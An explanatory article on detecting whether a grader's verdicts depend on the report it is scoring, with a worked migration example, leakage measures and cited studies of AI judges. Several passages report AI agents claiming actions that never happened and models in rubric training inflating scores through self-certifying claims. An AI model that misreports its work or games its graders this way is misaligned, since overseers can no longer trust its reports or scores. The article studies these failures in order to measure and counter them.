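# How to test whether an evaluator's judgements depend on the party being evaluated

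## How a report can influence its own grade

Much evaluation depends on judgement. A teacher marks an essay, a manager rates an employee, or a panel decides whether a project delivered what its sponsors paid for. Increasingly, the judge is an AI model scoring another AI model's work. The party being evaluated nearly always supplies part of what the judge reads, such as the work itself, a forecast, a self-assessment or a message saying that the job is done. Sometimes that material also changes what the judge takes the right answer to be, and the evaluated party then influences its own grade. Psychologists, doctors and computer scientists have all run into this problem, and they detect it in basically the same way, by comparing a grader's judgements after reading the material with the grader's judgements without it, or after reading something else.

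### The migration example

A company plans to move its billing system to a new platform by 30 June. An AI adviser predicts that the migration will finish on time, with some minor clean-up afterwards. In July a grader reads the project file, which includes the forecast, and decides whether the migration succeeded. The adviser gets credit if the grader finds that it did. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026), a theoretical paper on paid advice, uses a similar case in which providers compete to migrate a production system. A single language model could in principle read their reports, choose one, decide later whether the work succeeded and settle the payment.

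If "succeeded" meant only that a fixed list of automated tests had passed by midnight on 30 June, reading the forecast would not affect the verdict. Real projects have less clear-cut endings. Suppose the company switched over on 29 June and the invoices went out, but the monthly reporting module still ran on the old server in July, and customers lost access for two hours one Saturday. A grader who has just read a forecast of minor clean-up could easily count the reporting module as clean-up and decide that the migration finished on time. If the adviser had predicted an overrun because of that module, the same grader might well have called it the overrun. Both readings are defensible, and a careful, honest grader could reach either. But the forecast has influenced what the grader counts as finished, and the grader then uses that standard to score the forecast.

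A forecast can also affect what a grader looks for. A grader who expects delays may search the project log for them, while one who expects success may check only the switch-over date. Similarly, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, a positive result on the test under study can lead readers to search the comparison scan harder for signs of disease. Reputation can influence a grade too. *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a teaching text from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), gives the example of a supervisor who learns that an employee got a top score on a reasoning test and then rates that employee's decisions at work. The test score may influence the rating as much as the decisions do, and anyone who uses the rating to check whether the test predicts performance will find that it does. Psychologists call this criterion contamination,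 and the text adapts its list of such biases from a 1950 paper by Brogden and Taylor.

The *evaluator*, or grader, is the person, panel or model that produces the judgement. The *evaluated party*, here the adviser, submits a *report*, here the forecast. In other cases the report may be an answer, a piece of advice or an agent's description of its own work. The *label* is the grader's judgement against which someone scores the report. A *reference label* is a judgement of the same item from a process that the report cannot affect, such as a second grader who works from the same file with every trace of the forecast removed. The second grader can misread the project log as easily as the first, but the reference label is still useful because its errors do not come from the report. *Contamination* occurs when the report influences the label by a path that the evaluation is not meant to allow.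 Some influence is legitimate, since a grader may properly learn something from a report.

### Why a label is a distribution

If the grader with the forecast passed the migration and the grader without it did not, we still cannot conclude that the forecast made the difference, because graders do not always agree with themselves. Someone who passes the migration on Monday might fail it on Thursday without reading anything new.

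Researchers can easily measure how often an AI judge changes its verdict by submitting the same input repeatedly. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran each of four judges ten times on identical inputs at temperature zero, which should remove deliberate randomness from a model's choice of words. The main judge still changed about 5% of its verdicts on two standard benchmarks, and about 40% on the items where its verdicts ever differed between runs. Across the four judges, the flip rate on one of those benchmarks ranged from 0.13% to nearly 10%. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which used a temperature of 1, found that two judges changed their preference between a pair of answers about 14% of the time on average, and that one of them reached 56% on a single reasoning question. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) found that 21.2% of the outcomes on individual prompts changed in an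 identical rerun.

Some judges are more consistent. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), one model judged each of 774 agent runs eight times, and a single verdict matched the majority of the eight in 97.7% of cases. The amount of variation therefore depends on the judge and the task, and much of it occurs in close calls, such as the migration. People disagree over close calls too. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) reports that two experts who labelled the same runs of web-browsing agents agreed on 89.3% of them, though that figure combines differences between the experts with any inconsistency in each expert's own labelling.

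A label is therefore best thought of as a probability distribution over the verdicts a given grader could reach on a given item and report. The recorded verdict is one draw from that distribution. For example, "the grader passed the migration" becomes "the grader passes this migration 70% of the time after reading the optimistic forecast". The report influences the grade if changing only the report changes the distribution.

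The usual measure of such a move is the *total variation* distance. Take two distributions P and Q over the possible verdicts. An event A is any set of verdicts, such as "pass" or "a score of seven or more". Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event:

TV(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)|, over all events A.

With only two verdicts, the distance is the difference between the pass rates. If the grader passes the migration 70% of the time after the optimistic forecast and 50% of the time after the pessimistic one, the distance is |0.70 − 0.50| = 0.20. The fail rates give the same result, |0.30 − 0.50|. The distance runs from 0, when the two distributions are identical, to 1, when no verdict that can follow one report can follow the other. A distance of 0.20 means that exchanging the forecasts changes the verdict in at least 20 of every 100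 gradings. The true number may be higher, because changes from fail to pass and from pass to fail cancel out in the pass rate.

With more than two verdicts, total variation can detect a shift that doesn't show up in the average score. Suppose the grader can choose "on time" (2 points), "late but acceptable" (1 point) or "failed" (0 points), with the following chances.

| Verdict | After forecast A | After forecast B | Difference |
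|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Late but acceptable | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Failed | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The average is 1.2 points in both columns, so comparing only the mean scores would show no influence. The total variation is 0.20, which is half the sum of the differences and also equals the gap for "late but acceptable".

The measure has no sign, so it shows how far the verdicts moved but not whether they moved towards the truth. It can be applied to any two distributions. Della Penna applies it to the distributions of the actual label and the reference label, and calls the gap between them *leakage*. If a grader who never saw a forecast would pass the migration half the time, and the grader who read the optimistic one passes it 70% of the time, the leakage is 0.20.

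### Where the problem arises

Developers now train many AI models on graders' scores. A judge, usually another model, scores each response against a list of criteria (a rubric), and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more frequent. Here the response is the report being graded, and it can include claims about itself. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a training run in which the model increasingly claimed that its responses satisfied the rubric, even when they lacked the derivation or explanation the user had asked for. The researchers had a judge regrade such responses and told it to give no credit for the claims alone and to quote the text that met each criterion. The scores fell, but the stricter demand for quotations could account for part of the fall, so it doesn't show exactly how much the claims had raised the scores.

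Benchmarks that use AI judges have the same weakness. The best way to check an agent that books flights is to look in the booking database. But *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) points out that such checks are often slow or expensive, and can be destructive in a live system, where grading an agent could mean issuing a real refund. So a second model reads the transcript and decides whether the agent succeeded, even though the transcript may end with a polished confirmation of a booking that failed. Quinn and colleagues consider a wrong pass much worse than a wrong fail, because it releases a broken agent, whereas a wrong fail only requires a retry.

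*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) reports that in 616 of 1,730 failed customer-service runs, the agent's last message claimed an action that had not happened. Whatever the real outcome, three AI judges rated runs with confident closing language as more "completed" than runs in which the agent admitted failure, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. This suggests that confident endings raise ratings, but the runs that had them could also differ from the others in other ways.

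Li ran the randomised version with coding agents, and the effect did not appear. Judges saw a software patch alone, with the agent's own final message, or with a message the agent had written about a different problem. Adding the agent's own message changed the rate at which three judges accepted failed patches by −1.5, −0.5 and +0.6 percentage points, none distinguishable from zero. Perhaps the message added little because the judges could read the code itself. The result leaves room for an effect of up to about 3.5 points, but rules out a large average effect in that set-up. Even with no message, the same judges accepted between 40% and 66% of a typical agent's failed patches, so a high error rate is not in itself evidence that a grader was influenced by what the evaluated party wrote about its work.

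When a company pays a consultant, a forecaster or an AI agent according to how well their advice turned out, somebody has to judge how well it turned out. Della Penna wants the advice to influence the company's decision, since that is why the company pays for it, but insists that the report "must not write its own answer key". The paper proves theorems about what happens when a report partly determines its own grade, including that a false report can then earn more than a true one. It also proposes experiments but does not run them.

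This problem arises in medicine whenever researchers assess a diagnostic test against a doctor's final diagnosis and the doctor already knows the test result. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites a comparison of Doppler ultrasound with venography, an X-ray examination of the veins, that gave no indication that the venogram readers had worked independently of the Doppler findings. Any agreement between the two methods might therefore be partly due to the ultrasound's influence on the readers.

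### What a high score is worth

Suppose the adviser gives each of 100 migrations a 70% chance of success. Any grader would pass 35 of them and fail 15, and the other 50 are close calls like the billing system. Graders who haven't seen the forecast pass half of the close calls, for a total of 35 + 25 = 60 successes. Graders who have seen it pass 70% of the close calls, for a total of 35 + 35 = 70. The adviser therefore looks perfectly calibrated when the graders have seen its forecast, though it is ten percentage points too optimistic by the verdicts of those who haven't. Someone with only the forecasts and the 70 passes couldn't distinguish this adviser from one that could really foresee a 70% success rate.

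A larger sample does not remove the report's influence on the grade. Ordinary inconsistency mostly averages out over many items. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, a fifth of the single outcomes changed on a rerun, but the overall score moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 points. Contamination that pushes most verdicts the same way stays in the average, however many verdicts there are. With 10,000 migrations of the same mix, the adviser would still appear perfectly calibrated, and the result would look more certain. A more consistent grader would not help either, because the report could sway it to the same verdict every time.

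*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models an AI judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. One of the biases is a preference for self-certification, meaning responses that vouch for themselves. Training can raise the score by increasing bias alone, while true quality stays the same or falls, and a developer who watches the score sees only the total.

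A model's training score can rise whether or not its answers improve. *MetaRubric* (2026) trained a small model on medical questions with an AI judge's score as the reward, and had a panel of stronger judges assess the results separately. The reward rose while the panel's scores fell, and the training judge was found to have given high marks on criteria when the required information was entirely absent from the response. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) treats a rise in the training score as inevitable and "by itself uninformative", and re-scored the answers with two other judges that never saw the rubric. The models trained on the rubric came out slightly ahead of their counterparts there as well, in one comparison by 0.648 to 0.637. Those two judges still read the answers and could share some of the first judge's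 weaknesses, but their scores give at least some reason to think the improvement was real.

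## Which kinds of dependence are a fault

An essay's grade should depend on the essay. If a teacher gave every essay the same mark, students couldn't influence their grades, but the grades would be useless. To find a fault, an audit therefore has to establish how the report changed the verdict, not only that it did.

If the company had paid the adviser for a written migration plan and asked the grader to mark it, a better plan should get a better mark. When the adviser gives a forecast instead, the adviser's score should depend on both the forecast and the verdict, because it compares them, but the verdict should depend on the migration and not on the forecast. Some reports contain both material to be marked and an attempt to influence the mark, as when an answer ends with a claim about its own quality.

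A report can also supply true evidence about the world. For example, the forecast might mention that the new platform lacks a database driver the reporting module needs. The grader then checks the server log, finds the module still running on the old machine, and fails a migration it would otherwise have passed. Here, depending on the report makes the verdict more accurate.

Advice can also change the decision, and so the outcome. If the adviser warns of an overrun, the company may put two more engineers on the job and finish on time. A grader who then writes "on time" is describing what happened, although it wouldn't have happened without the warning.

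Dependence is suspicious when a report sways the grader more than its evidence warrants. The phrase "minor clean-up" can do this, although it contains no information about whether the reporting module matters. Sometimes the forecast and the verdict agree because both are right. If the adviser predicted that the migration would succeed, it did, and a grader who never saw the forecast would have passed it anyway, then the verdict doesn't depend on the report.

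### Agreement is weak evidence of influence

A swayed grader and an independent grader who happens to be right both agree with the report, so their agreement alone can't tell us which is which. *The LLM Effect* (2024) shows how to separate them. Expert annotators labelled transcripts with or without a language model's suggestions. Their labels matched the model's 43.9% of the time on average when they worked alone, and 71.5% when they saw the suggestions. We need both figures to tell that about 44 points of agreement required no influence and that the suggestions added about 28.

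Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how the same effect changes the model's own score. Crowdworkers labelled 200 excerpts from New York conversations about COVID and vaccines, with five people per excerpt and a majority vote on each label. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 when its output was compared with the labels of people who worked unaided, and 0.79 when the same output was compared with the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that were right with the share of the right labels it found.) The theme "basing decisions on data" went from 4 excerpts in the unaided labels to 19 in the aided ones.

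The failure rate on comprehension questions did not change significantly, so the researchers found no sign that the annotators had stopped paying attention. The experiment also does not prove that the assisted labels were worse. The unaided workers agreed with each other only at low to medium levels, and a suggestion may have pointed some people to a theme they had overlooked. But the suggestions contained no facts about the speakers beyond what was in the excerpts, and 0.79 is not an independent measure of GPT-4's accuracy.

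The same ambiguity arises when AI judges favour their own answers, since those answers may be better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with checkable answers and found that much of the preference was deserved, because the stronger models that preferred their own answers most also tended to have better ones. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) asked whether a judge shows favouritism even when it picks its own wrong answer over a right one. For each question that a judge had got wrong, they replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer and measured how often the judge voted for the replacement.

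A judge can side with a bad report simply because the question is hard for both the judge and the report's writer, and an auditor who counts such cases as influence will greatly overestimate it. Across the experiments that Roytburg and colleagues reproduced, the judge's uncertainty on hard questions accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. On a reading-comprehension test, a small Llama model gave its own wrong answers 33.5% of the vote, but gave other models' wrong answers 7.6 points more. Some judges did show real self-preference, including one Gemma model with an excess of 22.9 points.

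### The permitted path and the forbidden one

Della Penna distinguishes two paths that lead out of a piece of advice: a permitted one to the company's decision, and another to the label used to score the same adviser, which is dangerous unless the payment rule allows for it. The paper then defines a reference label that the second path cannot reach. In slightly simplified notation:

Y° = ρ(Z, E, X, U)

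Y° is the reference label for one adviser, and ρ is the procedure that produces it. Z is the public decision, E is the evidence from other advisers, X is the outside data that the grader may use, and U is the chance element in grading, drawn independently of the report. The adviser's own report, R, is not on the list. Della Penna calls this property *conditional influence-freedom*. With the decision, the other people's evidence and the outside data held fixed, exchanging the report leaves the distribution of the reference label exactly as it was:

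P(Y° ∈ A | Z, E, X, R = r) = P(Y° ∈ A | Z, E, X, R = r′)

for every event A and any two reports r and r′.

For the billing system, Z would include the chosen plan, the staffing and the switch-over date. E might be a second adviser's report, and X the server logs, the invoices and the record of the Saturday outage. A grader who sees only these produces a reference label, and a grader who also reads the forecast produces the actual label, Y. The leakage is the gap between the two labels, measured separately for each decision. Della Penna's ε is an upper bound on that gap across every report and every decision that could follow, so from a gap of 0.20 on one migration we can conclude only that ε is at least 0.20.

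A design that satisfies the definition on paper can easily break it by accident. If the adviser wrote the status summary in the project file, the report still influences the evaluation through X. Della Penna points out that splitting the work between two model calls named "decision" and "evaluation" does not help if the evaluating call receives a summary based on the report or a rubric that the report can change. The definition also does not require accuracy, so a grader who tossed a coin would satisfy it.

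### Why the decision is held fixed

Without Z, the definition would forbid useful advice, since advice that leads to a better decision changes the outcome and so changes any honest verdict. Leaving Z out can also hide contamination. Suppose the company keeps its team as it is after an optimistic forecast but adds two engineers after a pessimistic one, and the engineers improve the migration's chances.

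| Forecast | Decision | Pass rate, grader without the forecast | Pass rate, grader with the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Same team | 50% | 70% |
| Pessimistic | Two more engineers | 80% | 70% |

The optimistic forecast raised the pass rate by 20 points and the pessimistic one lowered it by 10, but the extra engineers happened to cancel the difference. An auditor who compares only the graders who read the forecasts therefore gets 70% both times and finds no influence. The opposite mistake is just as easy. The pass rates from graders who saw neither forecast still differ by 30 points, and an auditor who attributed that difference to the forecasts without looking at the staffing might accuse those graders of being swayed.

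The practical way to hold the decision fixed is to wait until the project is over and then change only the forecast that the grader reads, leaving the rest of the file as it is. Comparing a project that had an optimistic forecast with one that had a pessimistic forecast would again mix the forecast's effect on the decision with its effect on the grader.

### When the advice changes the outcome

Holding the decision fixed keeps its effects out of the leakage figure, but those effects can still make a record of forecasts misleading. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) describes a medical example. Tests on a man in a coma after a cardiac arrest indicate severe brain damage, so his doctors and family agree to withdraw life support, and he dies. The record shows a poor prognosis followed by a poor outcome, and it would look the same if the prognosis was wrong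 and he would have recovered. Blinding the person who records the outcome would not help, because nobody disputes that the patient died.

Mertens and colleagues add that such false alarms can spread from an older test to a new one when researchers compare the new test with outcomes that the older one helped to bring about. Continuing treatment just to check a credible prognosis would be cruel to the patient, so researchers look for cases where treatment continued anyway. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* followed 101 such patients at eight German hospitals. Two or more unfavourable signs within 14 days produced no false alarms. This is encouraging, but only about 33 of the patients had a good outcome, and zero errors in 33 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 9%. Patients whose treatment continued may also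 differ from those whose treatment stopped.

Scoring advice that affects decisions can also reward dishonesty. Suppose the company can migrate by route A, with a 50% chance of success, or route B, with a 25% chance. It asks the adviser for a forecast of each and takes the route with the better forecast. It then scores the adviser only on that route, using the logarithm of the probability the adviser gave to what happened. If the adviser is honest, the company chooses A and the adviser's expected score is ln 0.5, or −0.69. If the adviser claims that A has only a 20% chance but forecasts B honestly, the company chooses B and the expected score is 0.25 × ln 0.25 + 0.75 × ln 0.75, or −0.56. Lying scores higher because failure on route B is easier to predict. This can happen even if the grader makes no mistakes.

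The numbers come from an example by Othman and Sandholm, who proved in 2010 that the problem is general. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) restates their result: if a decision-maker always takes the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats the possible outcomes symmetrically can guarantee that a single adviser will give an honest forecast for the best option.

One remedy is to give every option some chance of being chosen. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) proves that this is necessary in a market with several experts, and shows how to score the forecasts. If the company takes route A with probability 0.9 and route B with probability 0.1, it divides the score on A by 0.9 and the score on B by 0.1. The probabilities cancel, so the adviser expects the sum of both scores whichever route the company favours.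 An honest adviser then expects −0.69 − 0.56 = −1.25, while one who lies about A expects −0.92 − 0.56 = −1.48. But the company must sometimes take the route it believes is worse.

Other remedies avoid the lottery. Hudson subtracts the average score of the other advisers from each adviser's score, so that no adviser gains by steering everyone towards a predictable route. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) scores the forecasts on a related quantity that can be observed whatever the company decides. Sometimes the forecast affects the outcome directly, as a public prediction about the stock market can. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that, for yes-or-no questions where this effect is limited, scoring rules can bring the highest-scoring forecast arbitrarily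 close to one that is still accurate after its publication. This is impossible with more than two outcomes.

An adviser may also want a particular decision, for instance because approval brings a contract. Boutilier proposed compensating advisers for decisions they dislike. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, instead accept the exaggeration and raise the approval threshold to match. Suppose the company wants to approve migrations with at least a 50% chance of success, penalises forecasts by their squared error, and knows that approval is worth 0.04 to the adviser on the same scale. An adviser who believes the chance is 50% can claim 70% without losing out, because exaggerating adds (0.7 − 0.5)² = 0.04 to the expected penalty, which is what approval is worth. An adviser who believes the chance is lower would lose more by claiming 70% than approval is worth. With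 a threshold of 70%, the company therefore approves exactly the right projects, though some of the forecasts remain inflated.

None of these schemes protects the grader from being swayed. Della Penna treats them as separate components that supply an incentive for honesty, which a swayed grader can undo.

### Influence and fixed bias

Suppose a grader passes 60% of close calls regardless of the forecast, perhaps because they are lenient, when the right figure is 50%. An adviser who has noticed this can still pander to the grader by forecasting 60% instead of an honest 50%. The forecasts will then look perfectly calibrated, and the expected penalty under squared error will fall from 0.25 to 0.24.

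Comparing the grader's labels after two reports cannot detect a bias that is the same after both. The grader passes 60% after either the optimistic or the pessimistic forecast, so the difference is |0.60 − 0.60| = 0. Comparing the grader with a reference label that passes 50% gives |0.60 − 0.50| = 0.10, so the bias counts as leakage even though no report caused it. Della Penna includes the bias deliberately, arguing that institutions commit themselves in advance to a reference process, "not to their own biases". The paper also describes a narrower measure, the largest gap between the labels that any two of the adviser's reports would produce, which captures the adviser's influence without the grader's bias.

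An auditor who makes both comparisons can distinguish leniency from influence. If the grader's score is 10 points from the reference whichever report it reads, hiding the reports will not change the gap, and the grader should be recalibrated or replaced. If the gap depends on the report, hiding or restricting the report should help. In Li's experiment, the coding judges accepted many failed patches even with no message attached, so hiding messages could not solve that problem.

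The two measures are also linked arithmetically. If two reports produce pass rates of 70% and 50% under the same decision, a reference rate of 60% is 10 points from each, and any other rate is more than 10 points from at least one of them. A gap between two reports therefore means there is leakage of at least half the gap against any reference that satisfies the definition, but reports with no gap between them may still be biased.

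The reference can be used to detect a bias only if it doesn't have the same bias. One of Della Penna's constructions, the "ghost" reference, runs the same grader on a randomly drawn report in place of the adviser's. This construction satisfies conditional influence-freedom, but our lenient grader would also pass 60% of those cases, so the measured leakage would be zero.

### A true fact that nobody else supplied

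The definition is harder to apply when a report persuades the grader with good evidence. Suppose the forecast includes this sentence: "On 3 June the finance director agreed that the reporting module could wait until August." The agreement is in an email that nobody put in the project file. The grader asks the finance director, who confirms it, and this removes the main objection to passing the migration. Graders pass the migration 90% of the time when they have read the forecast and 50% of the time when they work from the file alone.

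On a strict reading this is contamination, and the leakage is 0.40. The decision, the other advisers' evidence and the file were the same for both groups, and only the report differed. Della Penna's description of the migration marketplace supports this reading, since it ties each provider's payment to evidence from outside that provider's own report. Strictness is reasonable even about true statements, because the adviser chooses which ones to make. An adviser who mentions the email but not a customer complaint has tilted the verdict without lying. An auditor who takes this view counts the whole 0.40 and keeps the forecast from the grader. However, the reference label then rests on a mistake about what the company had agreed to, and the contaminated verdict is probably more accurate.

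The other answer is that the email is legitimate evidence, because it is a fact about the project, the grader checked it, and nobody would have objected if the finance department had filed it. The auditor should then add the email to the outside data, without the adviser's wording, and have the reference graders judge again. Suppose they now pass the migration 85% of the time. Then 35 of the original 40 points came from the fact, and the other 5 are leakage from the adviser's presentation or from something else in the forecast.

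This second audit can miss evidence that the adviser leaves out. Suppose the finance director withdrew the agreement on 20 June, and the adviser knew but didn't mention it. The omission would mislead both groups of graders, and the measured leakage would still be 0.05. Admitting the adviser's evidence therefore makes sense only if someone else looks for evidence on the other side, under rules fixed before the report arrives. Della Penna suggests independent challengers and evidence rules set in advance for a similar purpose.

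The better answer depends on what the label is for. A company that wants to know whether its migration succeeded should want the email in the file. If the label also determines the adviser's pay, the strict reading is safer until someone has done an independent search. An auditor can report both numbers, 0.40 with the email excluded and 0.05 with it admitted, and state which evidence the reference graders had.

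## What the judgements are compared with

A leakage figure depends on an estimate of what the grader would have concluded without the forecast. Nobody can observe that once the grader has read it, so auditors use a substitute. They can give the same grader a file with no forecast, or with a forecast drawn at random. They can also ask a different grader, build a label from other advisers' reports, or wait for an outcome that needs no judgement. These methods can give quite different answers for the same migration.

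### The same grader without the report

The simplest substitute is the same grader reading the same file with the forecast removed. The grader's leniency, the instructions, the company's decision and the evidence all stay the same. This is easy with an AI judge because the auditor can restart it as often as necessary, whereas a person who has read the forecast can't forget it at will.

However, a grader who normally receives a forecast may guess that a missing one was withdrawn by the adviser when things went badly. Suppose our billing grader passes the migration 70% of the time with the optimistic forecast but only 30% of the time when the forecast page is empty. Measured against the empty page, the optimistic forecast has a leakage of 0.40, which is twice the difference in pass rate between the two forecasts. Some of the 0.40 probably comes from the empty page, but the figure alone doesn't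 show how much.

Blanks affect image classifiers in a similar way. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a model that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan but switches to "healthy" when irrelevant parts of the scan are blacked out, although the tumour is still visible. The errors are consistently towards "healthy", so they don't average out. Researchers call this missingness bias, and measure it by comparing how often a model predicts each class on complete and on blanked inputs.

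Sridhar and colleagues reduce the bias with a small correction to the model's outputs, fitted so that predictions on blanked inputs match those on complete ones. An auditor should not use this correction. If forecasts generally push a grader towards a pass, it would push the verdicts on blanked inputs towards a pass too, removing some of the influence the auditor is trying to measure.

The type of blank also matters. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) compares six ways of hiding part of the input from a model that reads images and text. Black pixels still carry information, whereas masking makes the model ignore the hidden part. Masking requires access to the model's internals, so an auditor who uses a commercial judge can usually choose only the words that replace the forecast. A note that the audit office withheld some forecasts at random gives the grader less reason to suspect the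 adviser, provided that the note is true.

Some apparent blanks still contain information from the report. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) catalogues 26 methods that explain a model's prediction by removing parts of its input, and argues that blurring part of an image doesn't fully remove it, because the blurred version still depends on the original. Replacing the forecast with a neutral summary, such as "The adviser expects completion on time", has the same defect. The summary is less persuasive than the original, but the grader still learns what the adviser predicted.

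### A report drawn at random

In Della Penna's ghost reference, the grader gets a randomly drawn forecast instead of an empty page. Before the audit, the auditor fixes a list of possible forecasts and the probability of drawing each one. The reference is the resulting mix of verdicts on the same file. The probabilities may depend on the kind of project or on the company's decision, but not on what this adviser wrote.

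An auditor can easily break that last condition by accident. For example, if the auditor always swaps in the opposite forecast, the reference changes whenever the adviser's forecast changes. *Explaining by Removing* makes the same objection to LIME, a popular explanation tool, which in tabular data replaces a value with a random draw that depends on the original. Swapping in the opposite forecast is still a good way to see whether the grader reacts to forecasts, but it doesn't produce a reference label.

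The main result about the ghost needs only a few lines of algebra. Hold the decision, the other evidence and the outside data fixed. Let P_r be the distribution of the grader's labels after report r, and let D be the largest total variation distance between the label distributions of any two reports. If the ghost draws report j with probability w_j, its label distribution G is a weighted average:

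G(A) = Σ w_j P_j(A), for every event A.

Now take the adviser's actual report r. The weights add up to 1, so

P_r(A) − G(A) = Σ w_j [P_r(A) − P_j(A)].

Each difference in brackets lies between −D and D, so their weighted average does too. This holds for every event A, so TV(P_r, G) ≤ D. The leakage against the ghost is therefore at most D, whatever the adviser writes and whatever weights the auditor chose.

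To see how much better another reference could do, let R be the label distribution of any reference that the report cannot affect, and let ε be its leakage in the worst case. R is the same for two reports r and r′, so we can go from one to the other by way of R:

|P_r(A) − P_r′(A)| ≤ |P_r(A) − R(A)| + |R(A) − P_r′(A)| ≤ 2ε.

The first step uses the triangle inequality, by which a detour can't be shorter than the direct route. If we choose the two reports and the event with the largest difference, the left side becomes D. So D ≤ 2ε, and no reference can have leakage below D/2. The ghost's leakage is at most D, so it is at most twice that of the best possible reference.

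In the billing example, D is 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20, so the ghost's leakage is at most 0.20. It is at least 0.10, the minimum for any reference, and its exact value depends on the draw.

| How the ghost draws forecasts | Reference pass rate | Leakage, optimistic forecast | Leakage, pessimistic forecast | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pessimistic | 50% | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Half and half | 60% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
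| Optimistic nine times in ten | 68% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Always optimistic | 70% | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A fair coin does as well here as any reference could, while always substituting the second, pessimistic forecast does as badly as any ghost could. With more than two verdicts, even the best reference may be more than D/2 away from one of the reports. For example, if three reports each lead with certainty to a different verdict, D is 1. Any reference must give at least one of those verdicts a probability of one third or less, so it is at least two thirds away from the report that leads to that verdict.

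The theorem means that an institution can't refuse an audit by saying that no reference exists, because it can always build one from its own grader. But a ghost can easily make influence look small. Suppose nine advisers in ten promise "minor clean-up", and the auditor draws the ghost grader's forecast from their past ones. The ghost grader then usually reads the same promise as the real one. The optimistic adviser's leakage is only 0.02, as in the third row, and an auditor who checked only that adviser would find almost no influence. For the same reason, the audit misses flattery that appears in every report on the list and the fixed leniency discussed earlier.

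A random forecast may also not fit the file. For example, the grader might notice that the forecast describes a payroll system and ignore it. Drawing only from forecasts that fit the project avoids this problem, but someone then has to decide which ones fit.

Della Penna treats a fixed placeholder as a ghost that always draws the same report, so the theorem covers a blank only if a blank is one of the reports an adviser may submit. In our example, the blank's leakage of 0.40 exceeds the limit of 0.20 calculated without the blank. Counting the blank as a report raises D to 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40, and the limit then holds.

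### A separate grader

A second grader who never receives forecasts has no reason to be suspicious when one is missing. The decision and the file stay the same, but the grader changes, so ordinary differences in strictness count as leakage. Suppose the first grader passes the migration 70% of the time with the optimistic forecast, and the second passes it 45% of the time without it. The measured leakage is 25 percentage points. If other graders as strict as the second pass it 65% of the time when they read the forecast, then the forecast raises the pass rate by about 20 points and the difference in strictness accounts for the other 5. Blinded studies of human graders have the same problem.

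Agreement between the two graders can also mislead. If both overlook the old reporting module, their verdicts will match and the comparison will not reveal the mistake. Della Penna warns that separate prompts to one model can share biases and retrieved material. Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine AI judges from seven model families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, a judge had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. Kohli noted which items each judge got wrong and calculated how strongly these errors were correlated for every pair of judges. The average correlation was 0.391, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means identical errors. A formula from survey statistics, due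 to Leslie Kish, converts this into a number of independent votes. For k judges with an average correlation c,

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)c) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

Nine judges with unrelated errors would have counted as nine independent votes, and nine with identical errors as one. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, hardly better than the best single judge at 71.8%. A simulation of independent judges with the same individual error patterns predicted about 94%. Adding more judges of the same kind would not help much, because at this correlation the formula gives at most 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

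Judges might make the same mistakes just because some items are hard. To check this, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items on which people disagreed to a similar degree. The average correlation fell to 0.060, so most of the overlap had some other cause. The majority view may be wrong on contested items, but the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed. The two judges with the most similar errors came from different companies, Anthropic and Google. Asking all the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

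Kohli's judges are now old, but newer ones show the same pattern. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared ordinary AI judges, which reason in words, with two models that return only probabilities. On the 84 wrong answers about which one of these models, Jev, was most confident, three ordinary judges gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been independent. For the other model, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Human raters disagreed on most of Jev's confident errors, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings.

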